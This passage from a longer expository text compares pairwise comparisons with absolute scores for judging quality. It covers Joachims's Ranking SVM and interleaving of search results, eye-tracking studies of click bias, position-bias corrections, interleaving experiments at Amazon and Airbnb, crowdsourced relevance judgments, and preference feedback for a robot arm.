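Now the two pages appear only as the difference between their features, (0.5, −1) in the example. The program looks for a boundary that puts as many of these difference vectors as possible on the correct side. This is equivalent to an ordinary classification problem, so Joachims could adapt classification software he already had.

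The Ranking SVM is also close to the Bradley–Terry model. If the score is a page's utility, both methods depend only on differences in utility. Fitting Bradley–Terry to the same preferences would replace the slack for each pair with a penalty of ln(1 + exp(−lead)). When the preferred page trails by 3, the penalty is about 3.05 under Bradley–Terry and 4 under the Ranking SVM. When it leads by 3, the penalties are about 0.05 and 0. But a lead in the Ranking SVM can't be directly interpreted as the probability of a choice.

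Because all searches share one set of weights, a preference between two pages about statistics can help rank two pages of recipes, even if no chain of comparisons links them. This wouldn't be possible if each page had a separate utility. But the zero point is still arbitrary, so a high score doesn't mean that a page is good. And if a feature has the same value for every page in a search, it cancels out of every difference, so that search provides no evidence about the feature's weight.

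### Putting two rankings in one list

To test whether the learned ranking was better than the others, Joachims merged the results of two rankings into one list and looked at which ranking's results people clicked, a method now called interleaving. Counting clicks on each ranking separately would have had the same problem he had seen with LASER.

The merged list has to be fair to both rankings. However far down someone reads, the number of links they have seen from the top of ranking A and from the top of ranking B must differ by at most one. All links have the same format, so the person can't tell which ranking supplied them.

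In Joachims's example, someone clicks on links 1, 3 and 7 of a list merged from rankings A and B. Link 7 was fourth in ranking A, and by then the person has seen the top four links of both rankings. They have clicked on three of A's top four links but only one of B's, the top link, which both rankings shared, so A wins this search. One person with one need has in effect compared two whole rankings without knowing it. How often this person tends to click doesn't affect the result, just as a rater's harshness doesn't affect a comparison of two drives.

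The scheme can still favour one ranking when clicks are random. Suppose A ranks four pages as a, b, c, d, while B ranks them b, c, d, a. Someone who clicks on one page at random will favour B three times out of four, because b, c and d are all higher in B. *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* presents a version that corrects for bias. According to that paper, companies adopted interleaving because customers' clicks are noisy and their purchases are rare, and interleaving can detect smaller differences than showing each ranking to a separate group of customers. *Large Scale Validation and Analysis of Interleaved Search Evaluation* (Chapelle, Joachims and colleagues, 2012) compared interleaving with other ways of evaluating rankings.

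### The Striver tests

Joachims's search engine, Striver, sent each search to Google, MSNSearch, Excite, Altavista and Hotbot, collected up to 100 links from each, and ranked the combined results. The features it used for ranking included each page's position in the five engines, the match between the search words and the page's title or address, and about 20,000 others, mostly for particular websites and domains.

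He began with his own searches in October 2001, using Striver with merged results from Google and MSNSearch, and clicked on at least one link in 112 searches. He trained the Ranking SVM on some of these and tested it on the rest. With more training searches, the share of preferences it got wrong fell to around 10%, well below the shares for Google and MSNSearch. This comparison was somewhat unfair to the two engines, because the preferences from clicks always contradict the order on the screen, which came from Google and MSNSearch.

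The main test involved about 20 researchers and students in the artificial intelligence unit at the University of Dortmund. From 31 October, they used Striver as they would any other search engine. By 20 November they had made 260 searches with at least one click, and Joachims trained the Ranking SVM on these. From then until 2 December, Striver merged the learned ranking with one of three others, picked at random for each search: Google, MSNSearch, or Toprank, which listed every engine's first result, then every engine's second result, and so on.

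| Learned ranking against | More clicks on learned ranking | More clicks on the other | Equal clicks | No clicks | Total searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 29 | 13 | 27 | 19 | 88 |
| MSNSearch | 18 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 40 |
| Toprank | 21 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 52 |

All three differences were statistically significant at the 95% level. But the test treats each search as independent, and about 20 people made all 180 searches, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 180 separate people. In the comparison with Google, more than half of the searches had no winner.

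The learned ranking also depended on Google's. The match between search words and title got the largest weight, 0.60, followed by a place in Google's top ten, with 0.48. A page lost 0.38 if no engine ranked it first. Pages from the scientific literature site CiteSeer gained 0.22, which makes sense because the users were computer scientists. The test shows that a few hundred searches were enough to adapt existing rankings to a small group with similar interests. The win over Toprank supports this, because Toprank combined the same five engines without learning from clicks.

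### Where people look before they click

The extraction rule assumes that people see the links they skip, which Joachims couldn't check from clicks alone. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (2007), by Joachims, Granka and colleagues, tested this by tracking the eyes of Cornell undergraduates as they used Google to answer ten questions, such as where to find the homepage of a statistician named Michael Jordan, or where the tallest mountain in New York is.

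In the first phase, 34 students saw Google's normal results, and 29 of them produced usable eye recordings. In the second phase, the researchers recruited 22 more students, 16 of whom produced usable recordings, and randomly assigned each student to see the normal results, the results with the top two links swapped, or the whole page of about ten links in reverse order. When asked afterwards, none of the students had suspected anything.

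Eye tracking showed that students mostly read from the top. Before clicking on the third link, they had looked at the first link 74% of the time and the second 83% of the time. Before clicking on the fifth, they had looked at the fourth only 64% of the time. So Joachims's claim in 2002 that a person "must have observed" the skipped link was too strong. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because the eye tracker missed some glances. In 9% of clicks on the top link, it didn't record the student looking at that link.

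The study found two ways that clicks depend on more than the page itself. One is trust bias. Students looked at the first and second links about equally often but clicked on the first far more. To find out whether the first link was simply better, the researchers had judges assess each link's relevance from its title and summary. In the swapped condition, when the judges preferred the top link, students clicked on it alone in 15 searches and on the second alone in one. When the judges preferred the second link, students still clicked on the top link alone in 10 searches and on the second alone in 7. The normal condition showed the same bias.

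The researchers suggest that students trusted Google to put the best result first. But the students might also have clicked on the first acceptable link they read, whether or not they trusted Google. In the first phase, students who clicked on the top link had looked at the second one beforehand only 57% of the time. Under either explanation, a link's position influences whether it gets clicked. Order could also influence an explicit comparison, so an engineer who shows passengers two drives should vary which one comes first.

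Joachims and colleagues call the other effect quality-of-context bias. Judges ranked the links on each page by relevance, with 1 for the best. The links students clicked had an average rank of 2.10 in the normal condition and 2.45 in the reversed condition, so students clicked on worse links when the list was worse. A click therefore has the same weakness as a score in the experiments on tones and dictionaries, because it depends on what else the person has just seen.

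The raw position of clicks can still help detect a very bad ranking, however. Reversing the list moved the average clicked link from position 2.66 to position 4.03, a large enough change for an engineer to notice. The LASER result shows only that smaller differences in quality can be hard to detect this way.

### Which comparisons the clicks support

Joachims and colleagues measured the accuracy of the extraction rule by checking how often the preferences it extracted agreed with those of the judges. In the first phase, the rule agreed with the judges 80.8% of the time. When two judges each preferred one of two links, they chose the same one 89.5% of the time, which is roughly the highest agreement any rule could reach. In the second phase, the rule agreed with the judges 83.1% of the time, about as often as the judges agreed with each other (82.5%).

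The researchers compared the rule's accuracy with the 50% expected from guessing. Applied to random clicks, the rule would probably have scored below 50%, because it always contradicts the order shown, and Google's order is right more often than not. For instance, the study's figures imply that the judges preferred Google's first link to its second about 62% of the time.

The researchers also tried other rules, with mixed results.

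| Rule | Agreement with judges, first phase | Agreement with judges, reversed results |
|---|---|---|
| A clicked link beats every unclicked link above it | 80.8% | 83.0% |
| The last link clicked beats every unclicked link above it | 83.1% | 84.6% |
| A clicked link beats an unclicked link directly above it | 82.3% | 79.5% |
| A clicked link beats an unclicked link directly below it | 84.1% | 70.0% |
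| A link clicked later beats a link clicked earlier | 67.2% | 28.6% |

The last rule was based on the idea that people who return to the results and click again have found something better, but it agreed with the judges only 47% of the time over the whole second phase. The researchers suggest that students who saw reversed results read more of the list before their first click, so that click was already well informed.

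The rule about the link directly below always confirms Google's order, so it would never lead a learning program to change the ranking. Its apparent lead over the other rules in the first phase is misleading, because it would have been right about 62% of the time even if students had blindly clicked on the top link in every search.

People often reword a search and try again. *Query Chains* (Radlinski and Joachims, 2005) used these series of searches to infer preferences that can't be obtained from a single list of results. If someone searches for "oed", clicks on nothing, and then searches for "oxford english dictionary" and clicks on a link, that link is probably a good result for "oed" too. The 2007 study tested several rules of this kind. When students clicked on nothing in one search and then clicked on a link in a later one, the judges preferred that link to the top result of the earlier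 search 84% of the time.

Comparing a clicked link with links the student had skipped in an earlier search was less reliable. Agreement fell from 84.5% with normal results to 54.6% with reversed results, which is hardly better than guessing. Joachims and colleagues suspect this is because students had to remember the earlier links, which were no longer on the screen. Comparing two links a student had clicked on in different searches was no better than chance, at 51%.

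### Two arguments for comparing

The judges in the eye-tracking study ranked the results of each search together instead of comparing them in pairs. They saw the results on one page, in random order, and typed a number next to each. The researchers told them that only the order of the numbers mattered and that equal numbers meant equal relevance. The judges' agreement of 89.5% is evidence that people can order about ten links consistently, but the study didn't also collect scores on a fixed scale, so it can't show whether ordering works better than rating.

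Joachims and colleagues chose this method because, they write, people make relative decisions more reliably than absolute ones in many tasks. For this claim they cite page 109 of Richard Belew's book *Finding Out About* (2000), rather than any measurement from their eye-tracking study. A review in *Book and Software Reviews* describes the book as a gentle, textbook-style introduction to information retrieval.

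The main argument for treating clicks as comparisons is that a click's meaning depends on what the person saw, where the result was on the page and how good the alternatives were. This would be true even if everyone could score web pages perfectly, since nobody asked the users for a score. The argument is independent of the claim that people find comparing easier than scoring, which is about how they answer questions. The 2002 paper makes only the argument about clicks, and its success with Striver is no evidence that a passenger would find it easier to compare two drives than to score one.

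The two arguments also call for different remedies. An engineer should ask people to compare if they are bad at giving scores. But if a click is misleading because of where the link was, the engineer may be able to correct for the position and use the click as an absolute judgment, as Joachims later did.

### Correcting the clicks

In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) accept that preferences for clicked over skipped links are accurate, but object that these preferences always contradict the order shown. They instead estimate how likely people are to look at each position, and give more weight to clicks in positions people rarely look at.

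Suppose the page someone wants is at position 10 in 100 searches, and people look that far down in only ten of them, so the page gets ten clicks. If each click counts ten times, the total is 100, as if everyone had looked. In general, a click on a link that people look at with probability p gets a weight of 1/p. The method doesn't have to interpret the absence of a click, which could mean that the page was bad or that nobody saw it. Clicks on bad pages do no harm in the long run, as long as people who look at a good page are more likely to click on it than people who look at a bad one.

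To estimate p, the search engine sometimes swaps the top result with one further down. If a page gets clicks in 40% of searches at the top and 10% at position 5, people look at position 5 about a quarter as often as at the top. After a short trial, the engine can stop swapping results and learn from clicks on its ordinary ones.

The learning program is still a Ranking SVM, with one constraint for each pair of pages. But it now treats each click as a sign that the page is relevant, so the clicked page should rank above all the other candidates for that search, including those shown below it. This means that even a click on the top link produces pairs to learn from. The weight 1/p multiplies the penalty for violating the constraints from each click.

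The researchers tested this with simulated clicks on pages that human judges had rated from 0 to 4, counting a 3 or 4 as relevant. About a third of the simulated clicks were on irrelevant pages. As the number of clicks grew, the corrected method approached the performance of a Ranking SVM trained on all the judges' ratings. Without the correction, additional clicks hardly helped, because they repeated the same bias. With few clicks, however, the uncorrected method did better, because a handful of heavily weighted clicks can distort the corrected result. The correction also hurt performance when it was based on a large underestimate of how often people look at low positions.

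Joachims and colleagues then applied the method to a working search engine for scientific articles. They swapped results for seven days to estimate p, then trained on 21 days of clicks. They compared the new ranking with the old one by interleaving, and report that retrieval improved substantially. *A General Framework for Counterfactual Learning-to-Rank* (Agarwal, Takatsu and colleagues, 2018), which Joachims co-wrote, extended the approach to deep neural networks and to measures of quality that give more weight to the top of the list.

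Correcting for where people look doesn't remove trust bias, because people who do look at a bad page are more likely to click on it if it is near the top. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a model that covers both effects. For a page at position k,

P(click) = αₖ × P(relevant) + βₖ.

Here βₖ is the chance of a click on an irrelevant page, and αₖ is how much relevance adds to it. Suppose people click on relevant pages in the top position 80% of the time and on irrelevant ones 30% of the time, so β is 0.3 and α is 0.5. A page with a click rate of 55% in that position has a 50% chance of being relevant. At a lower position, where β might be 0.05 and α 0.25, a page would need a click rate of only 17.5% for the same estimate. If β is zero at every position, the model reduces to the correction for position alone.

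Such corrections work only as well as their model of how people click, and researchers have often tested them on clicks simulated with a similar model. *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias* (2025) also uses real clicks from the Chinese search engine Baidu, in a dataset with separate relevance labels for checking the results. In *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, Gong, Ai and colleagues (2026) point out that most existing methods mainly correct for position and can't measure how much bias remains. Their method estimates how much bias has entered the learned relevance scores and penalizes it during training. In their experiments on standard benchmarks, this improved the rankings, especially when position bias and trust bias were both strong.

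Google uses clicks on a far larger scale. In its ruling in the US government's antitrust case against the company, the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) describes Navboost, a Google system that records what people searched for and which results they clicked. According to a passage of the ruling in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*, Google trains Navboost on 13 months of user data, as much as Microsoft's Bing receives in more than 17 years. Google still uses explicit ratings too. It trains RankEmbed, a neural network that helps rank its results, on both search logs and scores from human raters.

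## Trials that collected the same judgments both ways

Joachims used interleaving to show that people preferred Striver's learned ranking, but he didn't check whether an ordinary count of clicks would have given the same answer. In 2008, Filip Radlinski, Madhu Kurup and Joachims ran such a check on the search engine of an online archive of scientific papers. They deliberately made the engine worse in steps, so they knew in advance how the versions should rank. In one series, they first stopped giving extra weight to important parts of a paper, such as its title, and then also shuffled the top results. In the other, they swapped two and then four of the top results with results from further down.

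They then tried to recover the order from people's clicks. They used eight absolute measures, including the number of clicks, how often searchers reworded a search, and how often searchers left without clicking. None reliably put the versions in the right order. Interleaving, which merges two rankings into one list and counts the clicks on each ranking's results, reliably ordered the versions correctly in both forms they tried.

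With more searches, the absolute measures might have worked too. The result is therefore about how much data each method needs.

Radlinski and his colleagues' main explanation was that interleaving gives people an easier task, because they only have to express a preference between two rankings. But a purely statistical effect could produce the same result. Some people click far more than others, and some searches are much harder than others. If separate groups see the two rankings, this variation can hide a small difference in quality. If the same person sees both rankings for the same search, most of the variation cancels out, whether or not people are good at comparing.

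### How much data interleaving saves

In 2012, Chapelle and colleagues added data from two major commercial search engines and a search system for scientific literature. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* that Chapelle and colleagues didn't discuss whether interleaving picks the same winners as an A/B test, in which a company shows each version to a separate group of people. After the 2012 study, Amazon compared the two methods in ten experiments. According to *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search*, interleaving was 60 times as sensitive as the A/B tests, and the two methods' estimates were highly correlated.

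Airbnb, the holiday rental site, needs sensitive tests even more. It wants to know which ranking leads to more bookings, but its users typically travel only twice a year and may search for days before they book, so an A/B test takes weeks. In Airbnb's version of interleaving, each ranking proposes a home for the next place in the list. If the two homes differ, the site shows them one after the other in random order, and a booking counts as a win for the ranking that proposed the home. If both rankings propose the same home, a booking counts for neither.

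Interleaving needed about a fiftieth as much traffic as an A/B test. Engineers once deliberately worsened a ranking by moving a random home to the top of the list. The A/B test took weeks to reach a result, while interleaving detected the loss of bookings from one day's data on a fraction of the traffic.

Zhang and colleagues also collected 29 cases in which Airbnb had tested nearly the same ranking both ways. The two methods agreed on whether the new ranking helped or hurt bookings in 82% of cases, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.6. Zhang and colleagues treat the A/B results as correct, but A/B tests are noisy too, so some of the five or so disagreements may be due to errors in the A/B tests.

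At least one disagreement had a different cause. Engineers had built a ranking that accepted a slightly lower chance of a booking to serve a second goal. In the A/B test, people who saw only this ranking booked about as often as everyone else. In the interleaved list, its homes appeared next to more attractive ones from the old ranking, people booked those instead, and the new ranking lost clearly. The A/B test was more useful because Airbnb would only show people one of the two rankings. The same problem arises with the faint jolt, which a passenger notices when comparing two drives but not when riding in the car.

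Smaller sites use interleaving too. Türkmen and Hienert (2026), in *Continuous Online Evaluation of Recommendation Strategies in Social Science Academic Search*, compared five ways of recommending related items on GESIS Search, a search engine for social scientists. People preferred recommendations that were similar in meaning over those that shared the same words or were predicted from eight years of earlier visitors' clicks. But each method's performance varied with the type of item, such as publications or survey questions. Reporting only the overall winner would have hidden this variation, much as pooling the comparisons of roast pork hid the two judges' different tastes.

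### Comparing without showing both

Airbnb also uses counterfactual evaluation, which helps explain why interleaving is so sensitive. Each person sees only one ranking, as in an A/B test, but the system also computes what the other ranking would have shown. When someone books a home, the engineers look up where the other ranking would have put it. Boyan and colleagues did much the same with clicks on LASER.

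In one of Airbnb's measures, a ranking gains credit when it placed the booked home higher than its rival would have. The credit for a lead of k places is

gain = 1 − γ^(k − 2),

and a lead of two places or fewer counts as a tie. The constant γ reflects how quickly people lose interest as they read down the list. With γ at 0.9, a lead of five places earns 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27, and a lead of twelve places earns about 0.65.

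This was the most sensitive measure Zhang and colleagues tried, and they report that it needed up to 100 times less traffic than an A/B test. The combined measure that Airbnb relies on needed about 15 times less. Over 30 experiments, the combined measure's correlation with the A/B results was 0.65, similar to that of interleaving.

The people in these experiments never saw both rankings, so they can't have found it easier to compare them. The savings came from engineers comparing the two rankings on the same search by the same person. This makes the statistical explanation of the 2008 result more convincing. Much of interleaving's advantage probably comes from this matching, so it is weak evidence that people judge better when they compare.

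### Grading web pages or choosing between them

*Here or There* (Carterette, Bennett and colleagues, 2008) tested how well people judge in each format, using six Microsoft employees who had experience judging web pages. For each of 51 searches, the researchers took the top five results from Google, Yahoo and Microsoft's own search engine, which gave about 12 different pages per search.

Each assessor judged every search once, in one of three formats. In the first, they graded each page as Bad, Fair, Good, Excellent or Perfect. In the second, they saw two pages side by side and picked the better one. The third format also let them say that one page was definitely better. Neither comparison format allowed ties. In both, an assessor could mark a page as Bad and never see it again.

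The paper's figures imply that two assessors gave a page the same grade about 43% of the time, against 24% expected by chance. When they compared the same two pages, they agreed about 75% of the time. It is easier to agree on one of two pages than on one of five grades, so Carterette and colleagues made the test fairer by converting the grades into comparisons. The page with the higher grade won, and a coin toss decided ties. Agreement rose to about 64%, still well below the 75% for direct comparisons.

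This result depends on the coin toss. Two assessors who each graded both pages in a pair as Good might still have agreed on which was better, so Carterette and colleagues tried assuming more agreement on the tied pairs. Direct comparisons kept a significant lead when the assumed agreement on ties was no higher than about 70%, and grades took the lead above 80%. Assessors agreed on only about 75% of all the pairs they compared, and pages with the same grade are probably harder than average to tell apart. Agreement above 80% on the ties is therefore unlikely, and the advantage of comparing looks real. Some of that advantage may come from the five-grade scale, since a finer scale would have produced fewer ties.

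When one assessor called a page definitely better, the other did the same only about a fifth of the time. Still, the second assessor preferred the same page more often when the first had said "definitely" (about 84% of cases) than when the first had expressed an ordinary preference (72%).

### How long each judgment takes

The six assessors took a median of 2.9 seconds to compare two pages and 6.3 seconds to grade one, and each of them was faster at comparing. But the format made comparing faster, because the winner of each comparison stayed on the screen for the next one, so assessors had often read both pages before.

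Carterette and colleagues therefore looked only at judgments in which a page appeared for the first time. The median comparison then took 3.9 seconds, 39% less than the median grade. This is a fair test because in nearly all of these comparisons the assessor had one new page to read, as when giving a grade. Adding a "definitely better" option raised the median to 5.4 seconds, so most of the time saved disappeared when assessors also had to think about how much better a page was.

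Each comparison took less time than a grade, but comparing every pair of pages would take longer than grading every page. Fifteen pages make 105 pairs, which would take about five minutes at 2.9 seconds each, while grading the fifteen pages would take about a minute and a half. Assessors who preferred page A to B and B to C also preferred A to C more than 99% of the time, so a sorting program can infer many of the answers. It can also assume that every other page is better than a Bad one. These shortcuts reduced the 105 comparisons to about 40, which would take roughly two minutes, still longer than grading.

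Carterette and colleagues reduced the number of comparisons further by asking only which of two search engines was better. Comparing two pages that both engines rank in the same order does not help answer that question. They chose the most useful pairs first and stopped once the losing engine could no longer catch up, so they needed only about as many comparisons as there were pages. Comparing was then faster than grading, but it no longer produced a full ranking of the pages.

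In *Evaluation Measures for Preference Judgments*, Carterette and Bennett tested on a larger scale how many comparisons an evaluation needs. They started with an average of 906 graded pages per search and converted the grades into 142,435 preferences per search. They then deleted 99.4% of the preferences at random, leaving about as many as there had been grades. The ranking of 58 search systems hardly changed, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.98. However, a real evaluation might need more comparisons, because people's direct comparisons sometimes contradict one another, while preferences derived from grades never do.

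### Untrained workers

Carterette's assessors were experts who each judged all the pages for a search, whereas crowdsourcing divides the work among many strangers. In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, Hui and Berberich (2017) tested whether the results hold for crowdsourced judgments. They chose 12 searches with 12 pages each, which gave 66 pairs per search, and collected at least three judgments of every page and every pair. Some workers graded single pages on a three-point scale, some picked the better of two pages, and some could either pick the better page or call the two equal.

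The workers' comparisons were almost as consistent as the experts'. Hui and Berberich combined the judgments of each pair by majority vote and checked every set of three pages for cycles. When workers had to pick a winner, 96% of the sets had no cycle, compared with the 75% expected from coin tosses. The result is stronger than it looks because the three votes in a set usually came from different people.

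When workers could declare a tie, only 75% of the sets were consistent. Almost all the inconsistencies involved ties. If the workers judged A equal to B and B equal to C, they often did not judge A equal to C. Two differences that are each too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one, as with Tversky's gambles. Hui and Berberich also found that workers disagreed about how large a difference had to be to count.

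They conclude that a tie option makes comparisons worse, because workers who had it agreed less with one another and with the trained judges of TREC, a long-running programme for testing search systems. But their figures also show that workers with a tie option were right more often when they did choose a page. On pairs of pages to which the TREC judges had given different grades, workers who had to choose picked the wrong page about 19% of the time. Workers who could declare a tie did so for about 31% of these pairs and picked the wrong page for only 7%.

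The crowd study partly contradicts the earlier one on speed. Once workers had finished reading, they took an average of 1.8 seconds to pick a page and 2.6 seconds to choose a grade, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. With reading included, a comparison took 34 seconds and a grade took 24, because these workers usually had two pages to read for each comparison.

Hui and Berberich timed each decision from when a worker clicked a button to reveal the possible answers. Many workers had probably made up their minds by then, so the 1.8 and 2.6 seconds may mostly be the time it takes to find the right button. The total times are more trustworthy. They also explain the cost, which was $9.36 for grading every page and $62.10 for comparing every pair.

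The comparisons cost more but produced better data. The workers' agreement with one another was 0.50 when they chose between pages and 0.17 when they graded them, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their choices also matched the TREC judges better than their grades did. This suggests that comparing helps untrained people to be consistent even when it doesn't save time.

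### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

Search relevance has no agreed correct answer, so agreement is the best measure available in these studies. Shah and colleagues included tasks with a known answer in their experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small jobs for pay. They ran seven tasks with 100 workers each. Each worker got one version at random. About half gave each item a number, and the rest saw the items in pairs and picked the one with the higher value.

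The researchers then ranked the items by each scorer's numbers and counted how often the ranking was wrong. For the taglines and the search results, which have no correct answer, "error" means how often workers disagreed with one another. The times are medians for the whole task.

| Task | Items | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 10 | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
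| Area of circles | 25 | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes in a paragraph | 8 | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Age of people in photographs | 10 | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between two cities | 16 | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 10 | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of image search results | 20 | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

In every task, people made fewer errors and took less time when they compared items than when they gave numbers. People who estimated the distances between cities in numbers ordered them little better than by guessing, which would be wrong half the time, while people who compared the distances were right five times out of six.

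Differences in harshness between workers can't explain this, because the researchers compared each worker's scores only with that worker's other scores. A worker who overestimated every distance by half would still have got the order right. The errors must come from inconsistency within each worker's scores, except for some that may come from ties, because the researchers counted two equal scores as half an error. Ties are more likely when people count spelling mistakes than when they estimate hundreds of miles.

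The tagline and search-result tasks come closest to asking people what they like. Comparing reduced disagreement by only 2 percentage points for taglines and 5 for search results, far less than the 29 points for distances. Two people can also sincerely prefer different taglines, and no format would remove that disagreement. An engineer who wants to know which drive a passenger prefers should therefore expect comparison to help less than the distance result suggests.

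The times are hard to interpret because Shah and colleagues don't report how many pairs each worker compared. If every item appeared in only one pair, comparers gave half as many answers as scorers. They would then have spent more time on each answer for taglines, circles and search results, even though their total times were lower. Spelling and distances were the only tasks in which comparing took much less than half as long as scoring.

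The later analysis gives some indication of how many questions comparers answered, because it needed pairs that linked all the items into a single scale. The pairs of photographs didn't link them all, so workers may have answered as few as five questions about age. The pairs of paragraphs, distances and notes did, and linking 16 distances takes at least 15 pairs. If all workers saw the same pairs, comparers therefore gave nearly as many answers about distances as scorers did, in little more than a quarter of the time. The time saved on spelling is less impressive, because an error of 40% suggests that many people skimmed the paragraphs and guessed.

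### Why an order made from scores is worse

Comparisons could not be more accurate than scores if people made them by scoring each item in their heads and reporting which score was higher. Each comparison would then be a calculation on the scores, and the data processing inequality, a rule of information theory, states that no calculation on a set of data can add information about what the data measure.

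The comparisons were more accurate, so Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare in this way. The rule still holds, but it doesn't apply here because the two versions of the task collected different data. Someone who sees two circles together can tell which is larger without estimating what share of its box either one fills.

This doesn't mean that comparisons always give a better scale, because each one provides at most one bit. Shah and colleagues worked out how accurate each format can be. For scores, they assumed that each answer is the item's true value plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ_c. If people give n scores, spread evenly over d items, the average squared error is

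dσ_c² / n.

With ten drives, 100 scores and a noise of 2 points, the expected squared error of a drive's average score is 10 × 4 / 100 = 0.4, so the average is typically off by about 0.6 points.

For comparisons, they used Thurstone's simple model, with a noise of σ_o on each judgment of a difference. They couldn't find the exact error, but they proved limits for the best possible method in the worst case. If people compare every pair equally often, the average squared error lies between

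0.0008κ × dσ_o² / n and (5/κ²) × dσ_o² / n.

Here κ depends on how far apart the items can be. If p is the chance that the best possible item beats the worst possible one, then κ = p(1 − p). It is near its maximum of 0.25 when every choice is close to a coin toss, and falls towards zero when some choices are nearly certain, because those choices give little information about the size of the gap between the items.

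The error is proportional to d/n in both formats, so comparing is better only if its noise is low enough. If comparing is better with a hundred answers about ten drives, it should also be better with a thousand answers about fifty drives.

### What the loose limits leave open

The theorem doesn't specify how low is low enough. If the best item beats the worst 95% of the time, κ is 0.0475, and the upper limit is nearly 60 million times the lower one. Even with κ at its maximum, comparing is guaranteed to win only if σ_o is less than about a ninth of σ_c, and scoring only if σ_o is more than 70 times σ_c. Almost any real task will fall between these limits.

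The standard large-sample approximation gives a more useful answer when the items are closely matched. The squared error for comparisons is then about 0.79 × dσ_o² / n, so comparing is more accurate than scoring if its noise is less than about 1.13 times the noise in scores. If people compared items by scoring both mentally and subtracting, the noise would be about 1.41 times that of a single score, and scoring would be more accurate. Comparing is therefore more accurate only if it is less noisy than subtracting two scores, as the seven tasks suggest it often is.

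The advantage of comparison shrinks as the difference between the items grows. When that difference is twice the noise, a comparison provides only about a fifth as much information about it as it does when the items are equal. The formulas also count answers, not the time spent watching recordings, so when viewing time is fixed, comparison needs a larger advantage in noise to outperform rating.

The error also depends on which pairs people compare. Shah and colleagues show that the upper limit on the total error grows with the square of the number of items if people compare every pair equally often. If the items form two groups with only one pair joining them, the limit grows with the cube. An analyst might then have to work out how motorway drives compare with city drives from answers about one drive of each kind. A sparse set of pairs does about as well as comparing every pair, provided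 that it connects the items in many different ways.

### Testing the estimated scales

Shah and colleagues tested which format gave the better scale in three of the tasks. They randomly drew five people who had scored the items and five who had compared them, estimated a scale from each group's answers, and checked both scales against the true values. They did this 100 times for each task. Before checking, they adjusted every scale to run from −1 to 1, so the test measured only the order and relative spacing of the items.

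| Task | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, scoring | Kendall's tau, comparing | Kendall's tau, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| City distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

Comparisons gave a better order than scores in all three tasks. For distances, comparisons had a tau of 0.547, which means that they put about 77% of the pairs in the right order, while the scale made from scores got 54% right. Comparisons also halved the squared error for distances.

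Neither format had clearly lower squared error in the other two tasks. Scoring did better on spelling by only 0.008, while each format's results typically varied by 0.1 to 0.2 from one draw of workers to the next. Comparing did better on piano notes by 0.064, with a typical variation of about 0.3. Shah and colleagues attribute the spelling result to the formats' similar error rates, 40% and 46%. This fits their theory, since a small reduction in noise may not make up for the information lost by not asking for a number. But such a small difference in one task is weak evidence for the point at which scoring starts to do better.

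Stretching the scales also removed the absolute values that only scores can provide, such as the approximate number of miles between two cities, so the test didn't count this advantage.

Shah and colleagues recommend a small trial before choosing a format. The experimenter asks some questions with known answers in both formats, then estimates and compares the noise in each. This works for questions about distances and spelling mistakes. A passenger's opinion of a drive has no right answer, so such a trial could measure only how consistent the passenger is.

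## Teaching robot arms by improving their proposed movements

The people in these trials judged web pages, circles and taglines that already existed. A robot arm can carry a cup across a table along any number of paths, too many to list for people to compare or score. In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (2013), Jain, Wojcik and colleagues had the robot propose a path and asked the user only for a slightly better one. Joachims was one of the four researchers, and the method brings ideas from his search work to robotics.

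Their robot, Baxter, has two arms with seven joints each, and it had to move groceries across a checkout counter. Planning software can find paths without collisions, but some of those paths are still bad. A knife should stay away from people, a carton of eggs should stay upright and close to the counter, and a heavy object shouldn't pass over a fragile one. These preferences depend on the object and its surroundings, so they are hard to program in advance.

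### Why not a demonstration or a score

Engineers often teach robots by demonstration: an expert performs the task and the robot imitates it. Jain and colleagues argue that this is very hard with an arm like Baxter's, because the expert has to show where the hand should be at every moment and how the whole arm should bend, and keep both consistent from start to finish.

They assume that users value some paths more than others, but not that users can put a number on each path. In this they follow Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), who developed the general method in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* and suggest that people may struggle to give consistent ratings. Neither paper measures how consistent people's ratings are. The robot study draws an analogy with web search, where users would find it hard to name the best pages for a query but can easily show, by clicking, that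 some results are better than others. The analogy is a reason to ask for improvements instead of perfect demonstrations, but it has no bearing on ratings.

Users can improve a path in two ways. In re-ranking, a simulator plays the robot's candidate paths, starting with the one the robot scores highest, and the user clicks on the first path that is better than the top one. This is a pairwise comparison. In "zero-G" feedback, the user takes hold of Baxter's wrist, which makes the arm feel weightless, and moves it to a better position at one point on the path. Zero-G helps when all the paths on the list are bad but in the right order, because no click could then improve the list.

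### One correction, step by step

The robot scores each path with a weighted sum of features, as the Ranking SVM does for web pages:

score = w · φ(x, y),

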